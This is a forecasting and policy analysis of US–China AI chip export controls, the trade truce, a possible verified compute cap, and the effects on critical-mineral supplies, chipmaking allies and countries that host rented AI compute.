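It is more useful to break the event into parts that have at least a few related cases. First, Washington has to concede something on AI chips or rented compute as part of a bargain. The 49% chance of some relaxation is a rough upper limit. Perhaps half of such relaxations would come from a bargain with Beijing, and the mood in Congress and the administration since November probably halves the chance again, leaving about 12%.

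Second, both governments have to publish the same commitment. Washington has relaxed export controls in or around talks with Beijing about five times: for ZTE, chip-design software, the H20, the Affiliates Rule and the H200. Only the Affiliates Rule appeared in matching public summaries. One case in five gives 2 ÷ 7 = 29% under Laplace's rule. Chip controls are more sensitive than the Affiliates Rule was, so 25% is a reasonable estimate.

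P(C) = 0.12 × 0.25 = 3%

The first input, the chance of a concession, matters more. C is about 1% if that chance is 5% and about 6% if it is 25%.

B and C need separate forecasts, because either can happen without the other. Trump said that in Busan he and Xi discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell, ABC News reports. Neither government's summary contained a commitment on AI chips, and Trump announced the H200 decision on his own some weeks later. If he approved Blackwell the same way, B would be true and C false. The reverse would hold if a text promised easier licences for rented compute.

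The numbers can respect this. Suppose C has a 15% chance if B happens and a 2.2% chance if it does not:

0.06 × 0.15 + 0.94 × 0.022 = 0.009 + 0.021 = 3%

About 70% of C's probability then lies in futures where Washington never permits a stronger chip.

The most comparable prediction-market figures are much higher than this estimate. In May, the probability on Polymarket was 10% that relief from AI export controls would be announced within four days. On Manifold, it was 16% for an end to controls on current chips, or a joint frontier model, during 2026. Neither market required a text from both governments. That requirement cuts the estimate here to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and November's curbs explain much of the remaining difference.

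### D: a verified limit by 2030

D requires a signed, legally binding text that sets a numerical limit on chips, compute or the size of training runs and allows outsiders to check compliance. The text does not have to be ratified. No government has ever accepted a cap on compute, so D has no past cases.

With no talks on a cap under way, the most likely route to D is a shock, such as a serious AI accident or a jump in capabilities that frightens both governments. I estimate a 25% chance that both publicly call for a limit by the end of 2028, which is the least certain estimate in this forecast. AI is advancing quickly enough to make a scare plausible, but a scare could just as easily make each side race harder.

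The governments would then have about two years to finish a treaty. Of the five arms control negotiations timed earlier, only New START took less than two years, which gives a 29% chance under Laplace's rule. But that list includes only talks that ended in a treaty, and inspectors would find chips harder to count than missiles, so 10% seems generous enough. If the governments do not call for a limit by the end of 2028, the chance of a treaty is perhaps 0.3%.

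P(D) = 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.003 = 2.7%, or about 3%

Lowering the 25% to 10% gives 1%, and raising it to 50% gives 5%. Changing the chance of finishing in time to 4% or 20% has about the same effect.

As a rough check, Metaculus forecasters in June gave a 9% chance of a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029. If the yearly chance stays the same, the chance from now to the end of 2030 is 14%. D also requires legal force, a number and inspections. If one in five agreements to limit AI had all three, D's chance would be about 3%. The match is partly luck, because one in five is another guess, but a 10% estimate for D would mean that most agreements to limit AI included inspections. Metaculus's 26% for signing a treaty before 2030 is less relevant because it also covers weaker treaties.

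### Whether the four answers fit together

Some combinations of estimates would contradict each other even if each looked sensible alone.

- **B and C.** The chance that both happen is about 0.9% (0.06 × 0.15). The chance of at least one is 6 + 3 − 0.9, or about 8%. That is well below the 49% for any relaxation at the past rate, as it should be, because most relaxations would satisfy neither question.
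- **A and C.** A truce that survives helps negotiators reach a larger deal, but a collapse does not rule one out, since the Busan truce followed a rupture. If C has a 3.4% chance when the truce survives and 1.4% when it fails, the average is 0.8 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 3%.
- **D and the shorter deadline.** The estimate for a compute cap by June 2027 was well below 1%. Spread evenly over four years, D's 3% would put about 0.4% in those first seven months. The true share is smaller, because nearly all the probability falls in 2029 and 2030.

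### What would change the estimates

Each row starts from the estimate of 6 December and assumes that nothing else has changed.

| Event | Question | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Either government announces an agreed extension by 31 December | A | 97% |
| No such announcement by 31 December | A | 65% |
| Trump and Xi do not meet at the G20 | A | 67% |
| Section 301 tariffs exceed the agreed levels | A | 67% |
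| China imposes major countermeasures over chips | A | 62% |
| The defence bill's final text includes the ban | B | 5% |
| The ban becomes law without a broad waiver | B | 2% |
| This Congress ends without a ban | B | 20% |
| Trump says he will allow Blackwell sales, with no ban in law | B | 70% |
| Lutnick leaves office | B | 5% |
| Both governments say chip controls are on the agenda | C | 8% |
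| BIS loosens the rule on rented compute by itself | C | 2% |
| No text by 30 June 2027 | C | 1.5% |
| The AI dialogue holds its first meeting | D | 3% |
| Both governments call for a limit by the end of 2028 | D | 10% |
| They do not call for one by then | D | 0.3% |

Before the events happen, a forecaster can check such rules for bias, because the possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to the present one. For A, an announcement by 31 December has a chance of about 46%:

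0.46 × 97% + 0.54 × 65% = 80%

If she had written 97% for an announcement and left the estimate at 80% without one, her forecast could only stay the same or rise, so her estimate today should already be above 80%.

A statement by Trump in favour of Blackwell sales would raise B only to 70% because officials carry out his decisions at very different speeds. His H200 announcement led to a BIS rule in about five weeks. But according to Caputo and Curi, the rule on rented compute came about six months after he first approved action against chip diversion.

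Forecasters should not add up rows that share a cause, such as Chinese countermeasures and a cancelled meeting in Florida.

The release of the bill's text on 8 December is the first of these events to occur. It raises the chance of a ban from 77% to about 86%, since only timely passage and the lack of a waiver remain uncertain, and lowers B from 6% to 5%. It should hardly affect A, because the 0.55 for American chip curbs was already based on the assumption that the measures would probably advance.

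### How to score the forecasts

A can be judged on 18 January 2027, after the grace period for late notices. B and C close on 31 December 2027 and D on 31 December 2030, each with one more month for evidence to appear. Missing evidence counts as No.

The 80% forecast for A will have a Brier score of 0.04 if the truce survives and 0.64 if it does not. That score cannot show whether the adjustments were worth making, because the final estimate equals the base rate. A fairer test is to record the estimate every Monday until the deadline, average the scores, and compare that average with the score of someone who stayed at 80% throughout.

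The other three questions will probably resolve No, and then almost any low forecast will look excellent. The forecasts that feed into them can be scored sooner. The 90% forecast that the final text would include a ban has already come true and scores 0.01. The 77% forecast that a ban will be law by 3 January will score 0.05 if it is and 0.59 if it isn't. The 46% forecast of an announcement on the truce by 31 December will score 0.29 if there is one and 0.21 if there isn't.

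For rare events, the logarithmic score is a useful addition. It is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. If the two governments did sign a verified cap, a forecaster who had said 3% would score 3.5 and one who had said 0.3% would score 5.8. Their Brier scores would be 0.94 and 0.99, which differ little even though one probability was ten times the other.

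## Effects on supplies of minerals, chips and machines

The truce has an 80% chance of surviving January, but a German carmaker or a Korean chipmaker still needs to know what would happen to its supplies if the talks failed. Companies in third countries buy Chinese minerals, sell machines to Chinese factories and run plants in China, so restrictions that Washington and Beijing aim at each other often hurt them too, and the extent of the damage would depend on how the talks failed.

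### Three kinds of failure

| Failure | Minerals | Chips and machines |
|---|---|---|
| Talks stall, but the truce holds | Chinese officials go on licensing exports of seven rare earths, quickly or slowly | US controls stay as they are, and Korean plants in China still need yearly American licences |
| The truce lapses | Controls return on five more rare earths, some battery materials and foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths; the ban on gallium exports to the US can follow | The Affiliates Rule again restricts foreign companies that listed Chinese groups own |
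| Both sides add new restrictions | China could refuse licences to countries that help Washington | Washington could stop allied firms from servicing machines in China, and Beijing could punish firms that obey |

Stalled talks would leave supplies as restricted as they were in late 2026. Since April 2025, China has required licenses to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep the magnets in electric motors working at high temperatures. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the truce never suspended this requirement. Stan reports that in November, with the truce in force, US officials were still complaining that magnets arrived too slowly.

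Either government can also target individual companies without ending the truce. On 22 June 2026, two weeks after the United States expanded its list of Chinese military companies, China restricted exports to ten American firms. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* described the restrictions as largely symbolic for magnet exports. But the ten firms included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are building mines and magnet plants meant to reduce dependence on China.

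A lapse would not stop shipments on 10 January, because most of the returning controls require licences rather than ban exports. Companies can also read the suspended rules in advance and prepare for them. New restrictions could do more damage because companies cannot prepare for them in this way.

Governments can keep adding restrictions while the truce survives, as happened with the rule on rented compute. The MATCH Act, the part of the defence bill that deals with chipmaking machines, would apply whether or not the talks succeed. The 80% figure is therefore not the chance that third countries escape harm.

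### How a restriction on the United States spreads

Besides its 99% share of primary low-purity gallium, China produces about 80% of the world's natural graphite, a battery material, The Straits Times reports. It refines about 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and makes 94% of the sintered magnets common in cars and wind turbines, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich energy-importing countries.)

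Export controls first disrupt supplies through licensing delays. Controls meant for the United States tend to create paperwork for everyone, because a customs officer cannot tell from a crate of magnets whether the buyer will resell them to an American defence firm. China introduced its April 2025 controls during the tariff fight with Washington, but they covered exports to all countries. A European motor maker had to explain who would use the magnets and for what, and Chinese officials had up to 45 working days to decide.

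Re-export rules extend an export ban beyond the first buyer. When China banned gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States in December 2024, it also threatened legal action against anyone of any nationality who passed Chinese material on to American customers. This gives a Japanese trader who wants to keep a Chinese supplier a reason to turn down American orders. American buyers then look for non-Chinese material and bid against European and Japanese buyers for it.

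Hoarding can make the shortage much larger than the original cut. Suppose factories outside China use 100 tonnes of a metal a month and hold one month's supply. A new export control reduces their deliveries to 80 tonnes a month. If they drew on their stocks, they could run normally for five months. But if they all try to increase their stocks to three months' supply within two months, they need 200 tonnes a month, and the monthly shortfall grows from 20 tonnes to 120.

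When China restricts exports of a mineral, the price outside China rises above the domestic price, because Chinese factories can still buy at home while everyone else competes for licensed exports. The IEA found that in 2026 gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. Gaps that wide make smuggling profitable and give manufacturers a reason to move production to China, which would increase other countries' dependence on it.

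For carmakers, the supply of rare earths matters far more than their price. Tripling the price would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, the IEA estimates, but a missing magnet can stop the assembly line. A tenfold rise in the price of graphite, by contrast, would make the average battery pack 45% more expensive, according to IEA analysis, so buyers of electric cars would notice it even if every factory kept running.

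### The disruptions of 2025

China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths on 4 April 2025. In May it exported about 1,240 tonnes of rare earth magnets, roughly a quarter of the 2024 monthly average. By early June, Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of the several hundred applications from European parts makers. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May, Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift in Japan on 26 May, and several European parts makers shut production lines.

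China issued export licences faster after the London talks, and by August its magnet exports had passed 6,000 tonnes a month, compared with a 2024 average of about 4,800. The IEA found that European prices for some of the restricted rare earths reached six times the Chinese level and stayed high after trade picked up.

The controls China announced on 9 October 2025 went much further. From December, companies anywhere would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods in which certain Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the value. A Japanese firm selling a $200 motor to a Korean customer would have needed one if the motor contained 21 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. China also said it would review exports for making advanced chips case by case, which would have given Beijing some control over supplies to TSMC, Samsung and the companies that build their machines.

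Beijing suspended the rule on foreign-made goods before it took effect, so nobody knows how strictly officials would have enforced it. The IEA estimates that the October controls, fully applied, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of the goods that depend on the controlled materials, not a forecast of losses. The United States and Europe have the most to lose, according to Global Trade Review's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms*. During the stoppages that spring, some plants lost days or weeks of output, but most car plants kept running.

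The Nexperia dispute of autumn 2025 shows how an American rule can contribute to car plants in other countries standing idle. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips, many of which cost a few cents. The United States put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on a restricted list in December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025 extended those restrictions to Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch government took power over the company's main decisions, saying it feared that the Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. The government denied acting for the United States, but court papers showed that American officials had pressed it about the chief executive in June.

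On 4 October, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the chips it made in Europe. Honda halted a plant in Mexico on 28 October and later estimated that the shortage cost about ¥150 billion (roughly $1 billion). Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages, and Bosch cut working hours in Germany. Beijing began to grant exemptions after the Busan summit, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. But the Dutch and Chinese halves of the company kept fighting over supplies and payments, so a deal between governments did not immediately restore normal deliveries.

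### How long stocks and substitutes last

Companies seldom publish their stocks, but the dates of the stoppages show roughly how long stocks lasted. Suzuki stopped production 52 days after the April controls began, and Honda 24 days after the ban on Nexperia's exports. These companies were among the first to run short, so most others had larger stocks or other suppliers. If China cut off magnets completely on 10 January 2027 and stocks again lasted 52 days, the first stoppages would come in early March. Firms that have added to their stocks since 2025 could last longer. Japan's government, which has stockpiled rare metals for decades, aims to hold enough for 60 days' use of most of them and up to 180 days' use of some.

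Switching to substitutes takes longer, and Beijing can restrict them too. The IEA reports that after April 2025 many magnet makers began replacing the restricted rare earths with holmium. China put holmium on its October control list, so it would become harder to get if the truce lapsed. Synthetic graphite can replace natural graphite in batteries, but China makes most of that as well. Silicon can replace gallium in some power electronics, with lower performance, but gallium has no easy replacement in advanced radar.

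These dates allow a rough forecast of one concrete harm, a mineral shortage that stops a car plant outside China by 30 June 2027. If the truce lapses in January, the chance is perhaps 50%, because companies have larger stocks than in 2025 and the governments might patch things up within weeks, as they did that October. If the truce survives, slow licences or a later rupture might still stop a plant, with a chance of perhaps 10%. Both figures are judgements. Together they give:

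0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%

Almost half of that risk remains even if the truce survives in January.

### What the MATCH Act would ask of the Dutch and Japanese

American toolmakers are barred from servicing machines in China's most advanced chip factories, but ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can still do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The MATCH Act is meant to close that gap.

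The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced in April, gave allies 150 days to match American controls. A committee text from later that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allowed 240 days and one extension of up to 60 days. Under that text, US officials would first list the machines that China cannot replace and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They would then ask allies to stop selling those machines to China, to refuse nearly all sales to the listed factories, and to require licences for servicing.

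If an ally refused, Washington would claim authority over that ally's machines because they contain American technology. The committee text covers foreign products with any controlled American content, and products containing chips that were probably made with American tools. Almost all modern chipmaking machines would meet that definition. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* notes one early concession, an amendment that dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which carve deep channels in memory chips.

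If the defence bill becomes law at the end of December and keeps the 240-day period, the allies' deadline will fall in late August 2027, or late October with the extension. The softened final version may set a different period. Either way, the Act is unlikely to cut off servicing in January, and Chinese factories can use the months before the deadline to stockpile parts.

ASML has the most to lose from tighter export controls. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of its deep ultraviolet machines, which print circuits on silicon, between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Estimates usually put ASML's loss at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in servicing, but up to $9 billion of Chinese sales, roughly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, could be at risk. ASML would lose far less under a rule that only required licences for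 servicing, if officials granted those licences.

Chinese chip factories might keep running for some time without outside servicing. ChinaTalk explains that many of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese employees or subcontractors who could work for the factories directly. Spare parts are a harder problem, especially the lasers that ASML's machines use up. Some experts expect unserviced machines to fail within a year, and China has no good replacement for advanced lithography. ASML could also permanently lose service work if factories learn to manage without its engineers.

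Dutch and European officials have objected strongly to the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" on 2 December, and EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). The outlet is Chinese state-owned, but the remarks fit what the Dutch government told POLITICO in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

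Objections may not protect ASML. If the Netherlands refuses to comply, Washington could restrict American components, including light sources that an ASML subsidiary makes in California. If it complies, Beijing could slow mineral licences for Dutch or other European buyers. IO+ reports that, under decrees China adopted in 2026, a foreign company risks severe punishment if it abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore be punished in one country for obeying another's law.

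Allied resistance has worked before. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to keep supplying it, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would cause as big a dispute, partly because the Dutch and Japanese have already accepted some American authority over chipmaking machines. The president could also drop the 1982 sanctions himself, whereas Congress would have to change the MATCH Act.

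### Korean and Taiwanese plants in a memory shortage

South Korea's risk comes mainly from its factories in China. Samsung makes 30–35% of its NAND flash, the memory that stores data, at Xi'an, TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, estimates. SK hynix was expected to make 40–45% of its NAND and 35–40% of its DRAM, the working memory in computers, in China in 2025, by TrendForce's figures. If Samsung makes about a third of the world's NAND and SK hynix a fifth, their Chinese plants supply roughly a fifth of the world total:

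0.33 × 0.33 + 0.20 × 0.43 = 0.20

Samsung and SK Hynix need American machines and parts for their chip plants in China. In August 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security ended the exemption that had let them import this equipment without licences (*Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025). Washington then approved shipments for 2026 only, and the companies must apply again each year after that (SiliconANGLE, *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear*, 2025). The 2026 approvals expire ten days before the truce does. If Washington refused to renew them, it would hurt two companies from an allied country even if the truce survived.

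Losing access to Western tools and parts would not immediately close Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China, since they already have most of their machines. But the plants would struggle to upgrade, and shortages of spare parts would gradually reduce output. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies are increasing equipment spending in China through 2027 while access to Western tools becomes less predictable. The MATCH Act's April text exempted existing foreign-owned factories from its countrywide ban, so its supporters did not mean to shut the Korean plants.

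Delays in export approvals can disrupt investment even without a refusal. SK hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, had planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York state, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). It gave up its option on the land after SK hynix's request to send more equipment to its plant in Dalian, China, stalled in Washington. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026) attributes news of the decision to a Reuters report of 4 December. Solidigm is looking at sites worldwide and may still build the plants elsewhere.

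The current memory shortage would make any loss of output more harmful. In 2023, memory makers had a glut and were cutting production, so idle production lines could have replaced lost Chinese output. In late 2026 they have little spare capacity. If buyers use 1% less memory for every 5% rise in price, losing 5% of world supply would raise prices by about 25%, and makers of phones, cars and servers in every country would pay more. The shortage also makes a cut-off less likely, because it gives Washington a strong reason to renew the Korean licences.

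Chinese memory makers offer some relief. S&P Global (2026) reports that HP, Dell, Acer and Asus were considering their first purchases from Chinese suppliers early in the year. If the Chinese company CXMT sells more DRAM for phones and computers, the Korean firms and America's Micron can make more for cars. The MATCH Act would work against this because it targets the factories of CXMT and other companies.

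Taiwan has less at stake in factories on the mainland. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, lost its exemption for a plant in Nanjing at the end of 2025, but the plant makes older chips and is a small part of its business. TSMC also depends less on Chinese customers than the toolmakers do. It already cannot make the most powerful AI chips for those customers, and Nvidia and others would take any advanced capacity that became available. A shortage of rare earths for its machine suppliers is probably a bigger threat to TSMC than losing the Nanjing plant.

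### Leaks, quick deals and new supply

Past restrictions have often hurt less than people feared. Buyers got around China's antimony ban: between December 2024 and April 2025, the United States imported more than 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Chinese engineers got around American controls by learning to make advanced chips with older ASML machines that they could still buy. But evasion helps some buyers more than others, because a few drums of antimony are far easier to smuggle than a steady supply of magnets built to one carmaker's design.

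The disruptions of 2025 eased within weeks or months because talks succeeded. Licensing sped up after the London talks, and as part of the Busan truce Beijing suspended its October controls and began to exempt Nexperia's chips. These recoveries therefore don't show that supplies recover after failed talks. If the truce lapses and the two sides stop bargaining, the next disruption could last much longer.

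New supply is the best long-term solution, but new mines typically take about eight years to develop. The IEA found that mineral refining became more concentrated in 2025, with rare earths a notable exception because of American projects and higher Malaysian output. But by 2035, planned magnet production outside the dominant supplier will be enough to use only about a third of the rare earths that mines outside it are expected to produce. Stockpiles would help sooner, and the IEA puts the net cost of holding 11 high-risk materials at less than $900 million a year for all countries outside the dominant supplier.

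Japan has tried the longest to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. After China held back exports in 2010 and some prices rose tenfold, Japan financed an Australian producer, Lynas, and cut China's share of its rare-earth supply from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. Prices collapsed during that period, and Molycorp, the main American producer, went bankrupt in 2015. In July 2025, the US Defense Department tried to prevent a repeat by guaranteeing a minimum price for ten years to MP Materials, which now runs Molycorp's old mine, for its main magnet material.

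## Effects on countries that host or rent AI compute

Chinese companies also rent compute from data centres in third countries. The rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 restricts these rentals and makes American chips harder for almost everyone in five countries to obtain. The truce does not cover the rule, and the defence bill would oblige the Commerce Department to keep requiring licences for remote access. The rule will therefore probably continue to affect host countries whether or not the January talks succeed.

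### What the November rule requires

BIS long treated renting out compute differently from shipping chips. It concluded in 2009 and repeated in 2014 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). TechSpot quotes a Singapore data-centre executive who called renting chips abroad "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware legally.

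Under the new rule, anyone who sends advanced chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if they know that it will supply a "significant" amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million. At 15,840 per H200, that comes to:

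12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = 758 chips

These would fill about 95 standard servers, which is a lot for a university but little for a company that trains leading AI models on tens of thousands of chips. The rule adds together linked data centres that function as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the work across them.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies after its chips arrive, the owner or operator needs a licence. BIS will review applications case by case. Operators that were already over the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products to show users, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

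A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS says the risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere is higher than normal in these countries. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The rule also restores older licence requirements for other groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Shipments already on their way had a conditional 30-day grace period.

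BIS calls the control on data centres a "logical extension" of its existing ones. By this reasoning, if a Chinese company may not buy a chip because it could help develop weapons or cyberattacks, the company should not be able to use the same chip remotely. The strongest objections are about what Washington gives up. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026), unregulated rentals let the US government see some of what Chinese technology companies are doing, preserve American market share and allow Washington to threaten to cut off access later. The threat has real value, but Washington can only benefit from it by cutting off access at some point, as it has now begun to do.

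The rule will probably outlast the Nvidia scandal, although *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to that scandal. BIS was already studying Chinese rentals of AI compute in August, after a powerful Chinese model called Kimi K3 drew attention to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

### How much compute China rents

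The Institute for Progress based its forecast that China would rent nearly a third of its compute on a count of Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). To compare different chips, it converted them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. (The H100 calculates as fast as the H200 but has less memory.) China's total would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million:

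2.8 ÷ 8.8 = 32%

The forecast assumed that pre-rule trends would continue. If rentals stayed at 1 million and nothing replaced the lost growth, China would have 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. That is 20% below the forecast but about 50% more than a year earlier.

The rented part is especially hard to check because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, starts with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that large American cloud providers own, about 80% of all those sold since 2022. After allowing for what American AI developers rent, it concludes that Chinese companies could be using from 670,000 to 9 million of them. The institute's 1 million is near the bottom of that range, so the true share could be much higher than a third.

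Two ChinaTalk articles, both titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, reached lower totals by different methods. Zakaria counted chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and likely cloud access, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Corvino estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and got 2.8 million. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino published a day later, knew Zakaria's figure and admits to a good deal of guesswork. Both totals are well below 4.6 million, but a few months between estimates makes a large difference when a country's compute nearly doubles in a year.

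Early reports suggest that the rule is hurting Chinese developers. *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), from the South Korean outlet inews24, reports that Zhipu was having trouble finishing a model it had planned to release in November. It also reports that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses overseas compute. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

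That would be a modest change. The institute put the lag at about six and a half months in October, even though it estimated that the United States had 16 times as much compute for training. It attributed the short lag in large part to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. If distillation remains possible, losing rented compute may slow Chinese developers less than one would expect from the chip numbers.

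The forecast also gives a rough idea of how much revenue is at stake for host countries. If each H100-equivalent earns $1,500 a month, the expected 1.8 million additional chips would bring in about $32 billion a year. Hosts would not lose all of that revenue, because other customers also want the chips.

### Responses from operators and governments

Companies have reacted faster than governments. According to 정, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The reported halt goes further than the rule, which requires licences and exempts American-owned buyers. Nvidia has an extra reason for caution while Congress and its own board investigate its compliance. DAMAC, an Emirati company that had reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia-based compute, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the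 day after the rule took effect.

Singapore's government is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Malaysia has required permits and 30 days' notice for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. Those permits help stop chips from leaving Malaysia for China, but they don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside Malaysia.

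Host governments will also face closer inspection. Washington plans to increase its export-control officers abroad from eight in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and to 65 a year later if Congress provides the money. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion, and may blacklist the companies involved.

**Aligning with US rules** means turning away large Chinese customers and policing resale. The Emirati company G42 aligned in 2024, when it agreed to remove Huawei equipment and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. A country that aligns loses Chinese business and risks retaliation from Beijing, and it still isn't guaranteed a chip licence. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the returns on data centres and finds that getting them running quickly matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks.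 A data centre waiting for a chip licence loses money just as one waiting for a power connection does, so a government that aligns should bargain to come off the five-country list.

**Keeping separate systems** would let a country serve American and Chinese customers from different data centres. The country would pay for duplicate networks and staff, and the Chinese side would have to stay under the threshold, get a licence or use other chips. The boundary between the systems is also hard to draw. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American hardware already helps Chinese models spread. The rule is based on where a customer has its headquarters, so a Thai bank that runs a downloaded Chinese model on rented American chips does not appear to count towards the threshold. If a Chinese company runs the model for the bank, the same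 chips might count.

**Buying Chinese chips** avoids the need for American licences, but the chips are in short supply. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships, ServerNews reports. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026). Huawei has moved up the release of a new training chip to early 2027, but Chinese developers will want most of the supply.

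Chinese chips also carry a legal risk. In May 2025, BIS warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules, and Beijing threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the warning. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project built on Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later.

For most host countries, aligning with the United States seems to have the fewest drawbacks for now, because far more American chips are available. That could change if Washington grants few export licences or Huawei solves its production problems.

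### Who would lose from a successful deal

If Washington let China buy more H200s, Chinese orders would compete with other countries' orders for factory capacity and memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule on such sales, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), protects supplies for American buyers but not for buyers in countries such as Malaysia or India.

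The delay would probably be modest. The January rule caps sales to China at nearly 900,000 H200s, worth about $31 billion at roughly $35,000 each. Nvidia's data-centre business was selling about $430 billion a year at its October rate, so sales at that cap would give China around 7% of the total. If all those chips came out of other customers' orders, a 12-month wait would become about 13 months (12 ÷ 0.93). The delay would be shorter if Nvidia could use older production lines or sell the H200s already waiting in Hong Kong.

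A deal could also hurt data-centre operators. Chinese companies rented in Malaysia largely because they could not install the same chips at home. If they could buy the chips freely, an operator that had built for them might have to find other tenants. Looser rules on rentals would instead hurt operators that had already given up Chinese customers or paid for separate networks. A competitor might then serve the customers DAMAC had planned to serve.

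### Security risks, in proportion

The best-supported risk is that both powers will press third countries to choose sides. The United States has written its threats into the November rule. A data-centre owner that drops a Chinese customer to satisfy BIS could face penalties under the same Chinese decrees that put ASML at risk. A division of the world into two closed technology blocs as a result of this pressure is more speculative. So far, most hosts have tried to do business with both sides.

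Losing the US–China channel for AI incidents would matter less now, because the two governments have not explained how it would work. A working channel might one day stop Washington and Beijing from misreading an AI-driven cyberattack that passed through a third country's networks. But no incident has tested it, and the two governments can also talk through embassies and military hotlines.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that large data centres could also become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. A country that hosts a large share of an American company's compute would take on some of that risk even if the talks went well.

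A crisis over Taiwan would do the most damage. A blockade would cut off every host country's supply of new chips from TSMC, although data centres could keep using the chips they had. It is unclear whether failed chip talks would make such a crisis more likely. Some people argue that export controls reduce Beijing's stake in keeping Taiwan's factories running. But Beijing's claim to Taiwan long predates AI, and China would lose much more than access to chips in a war.

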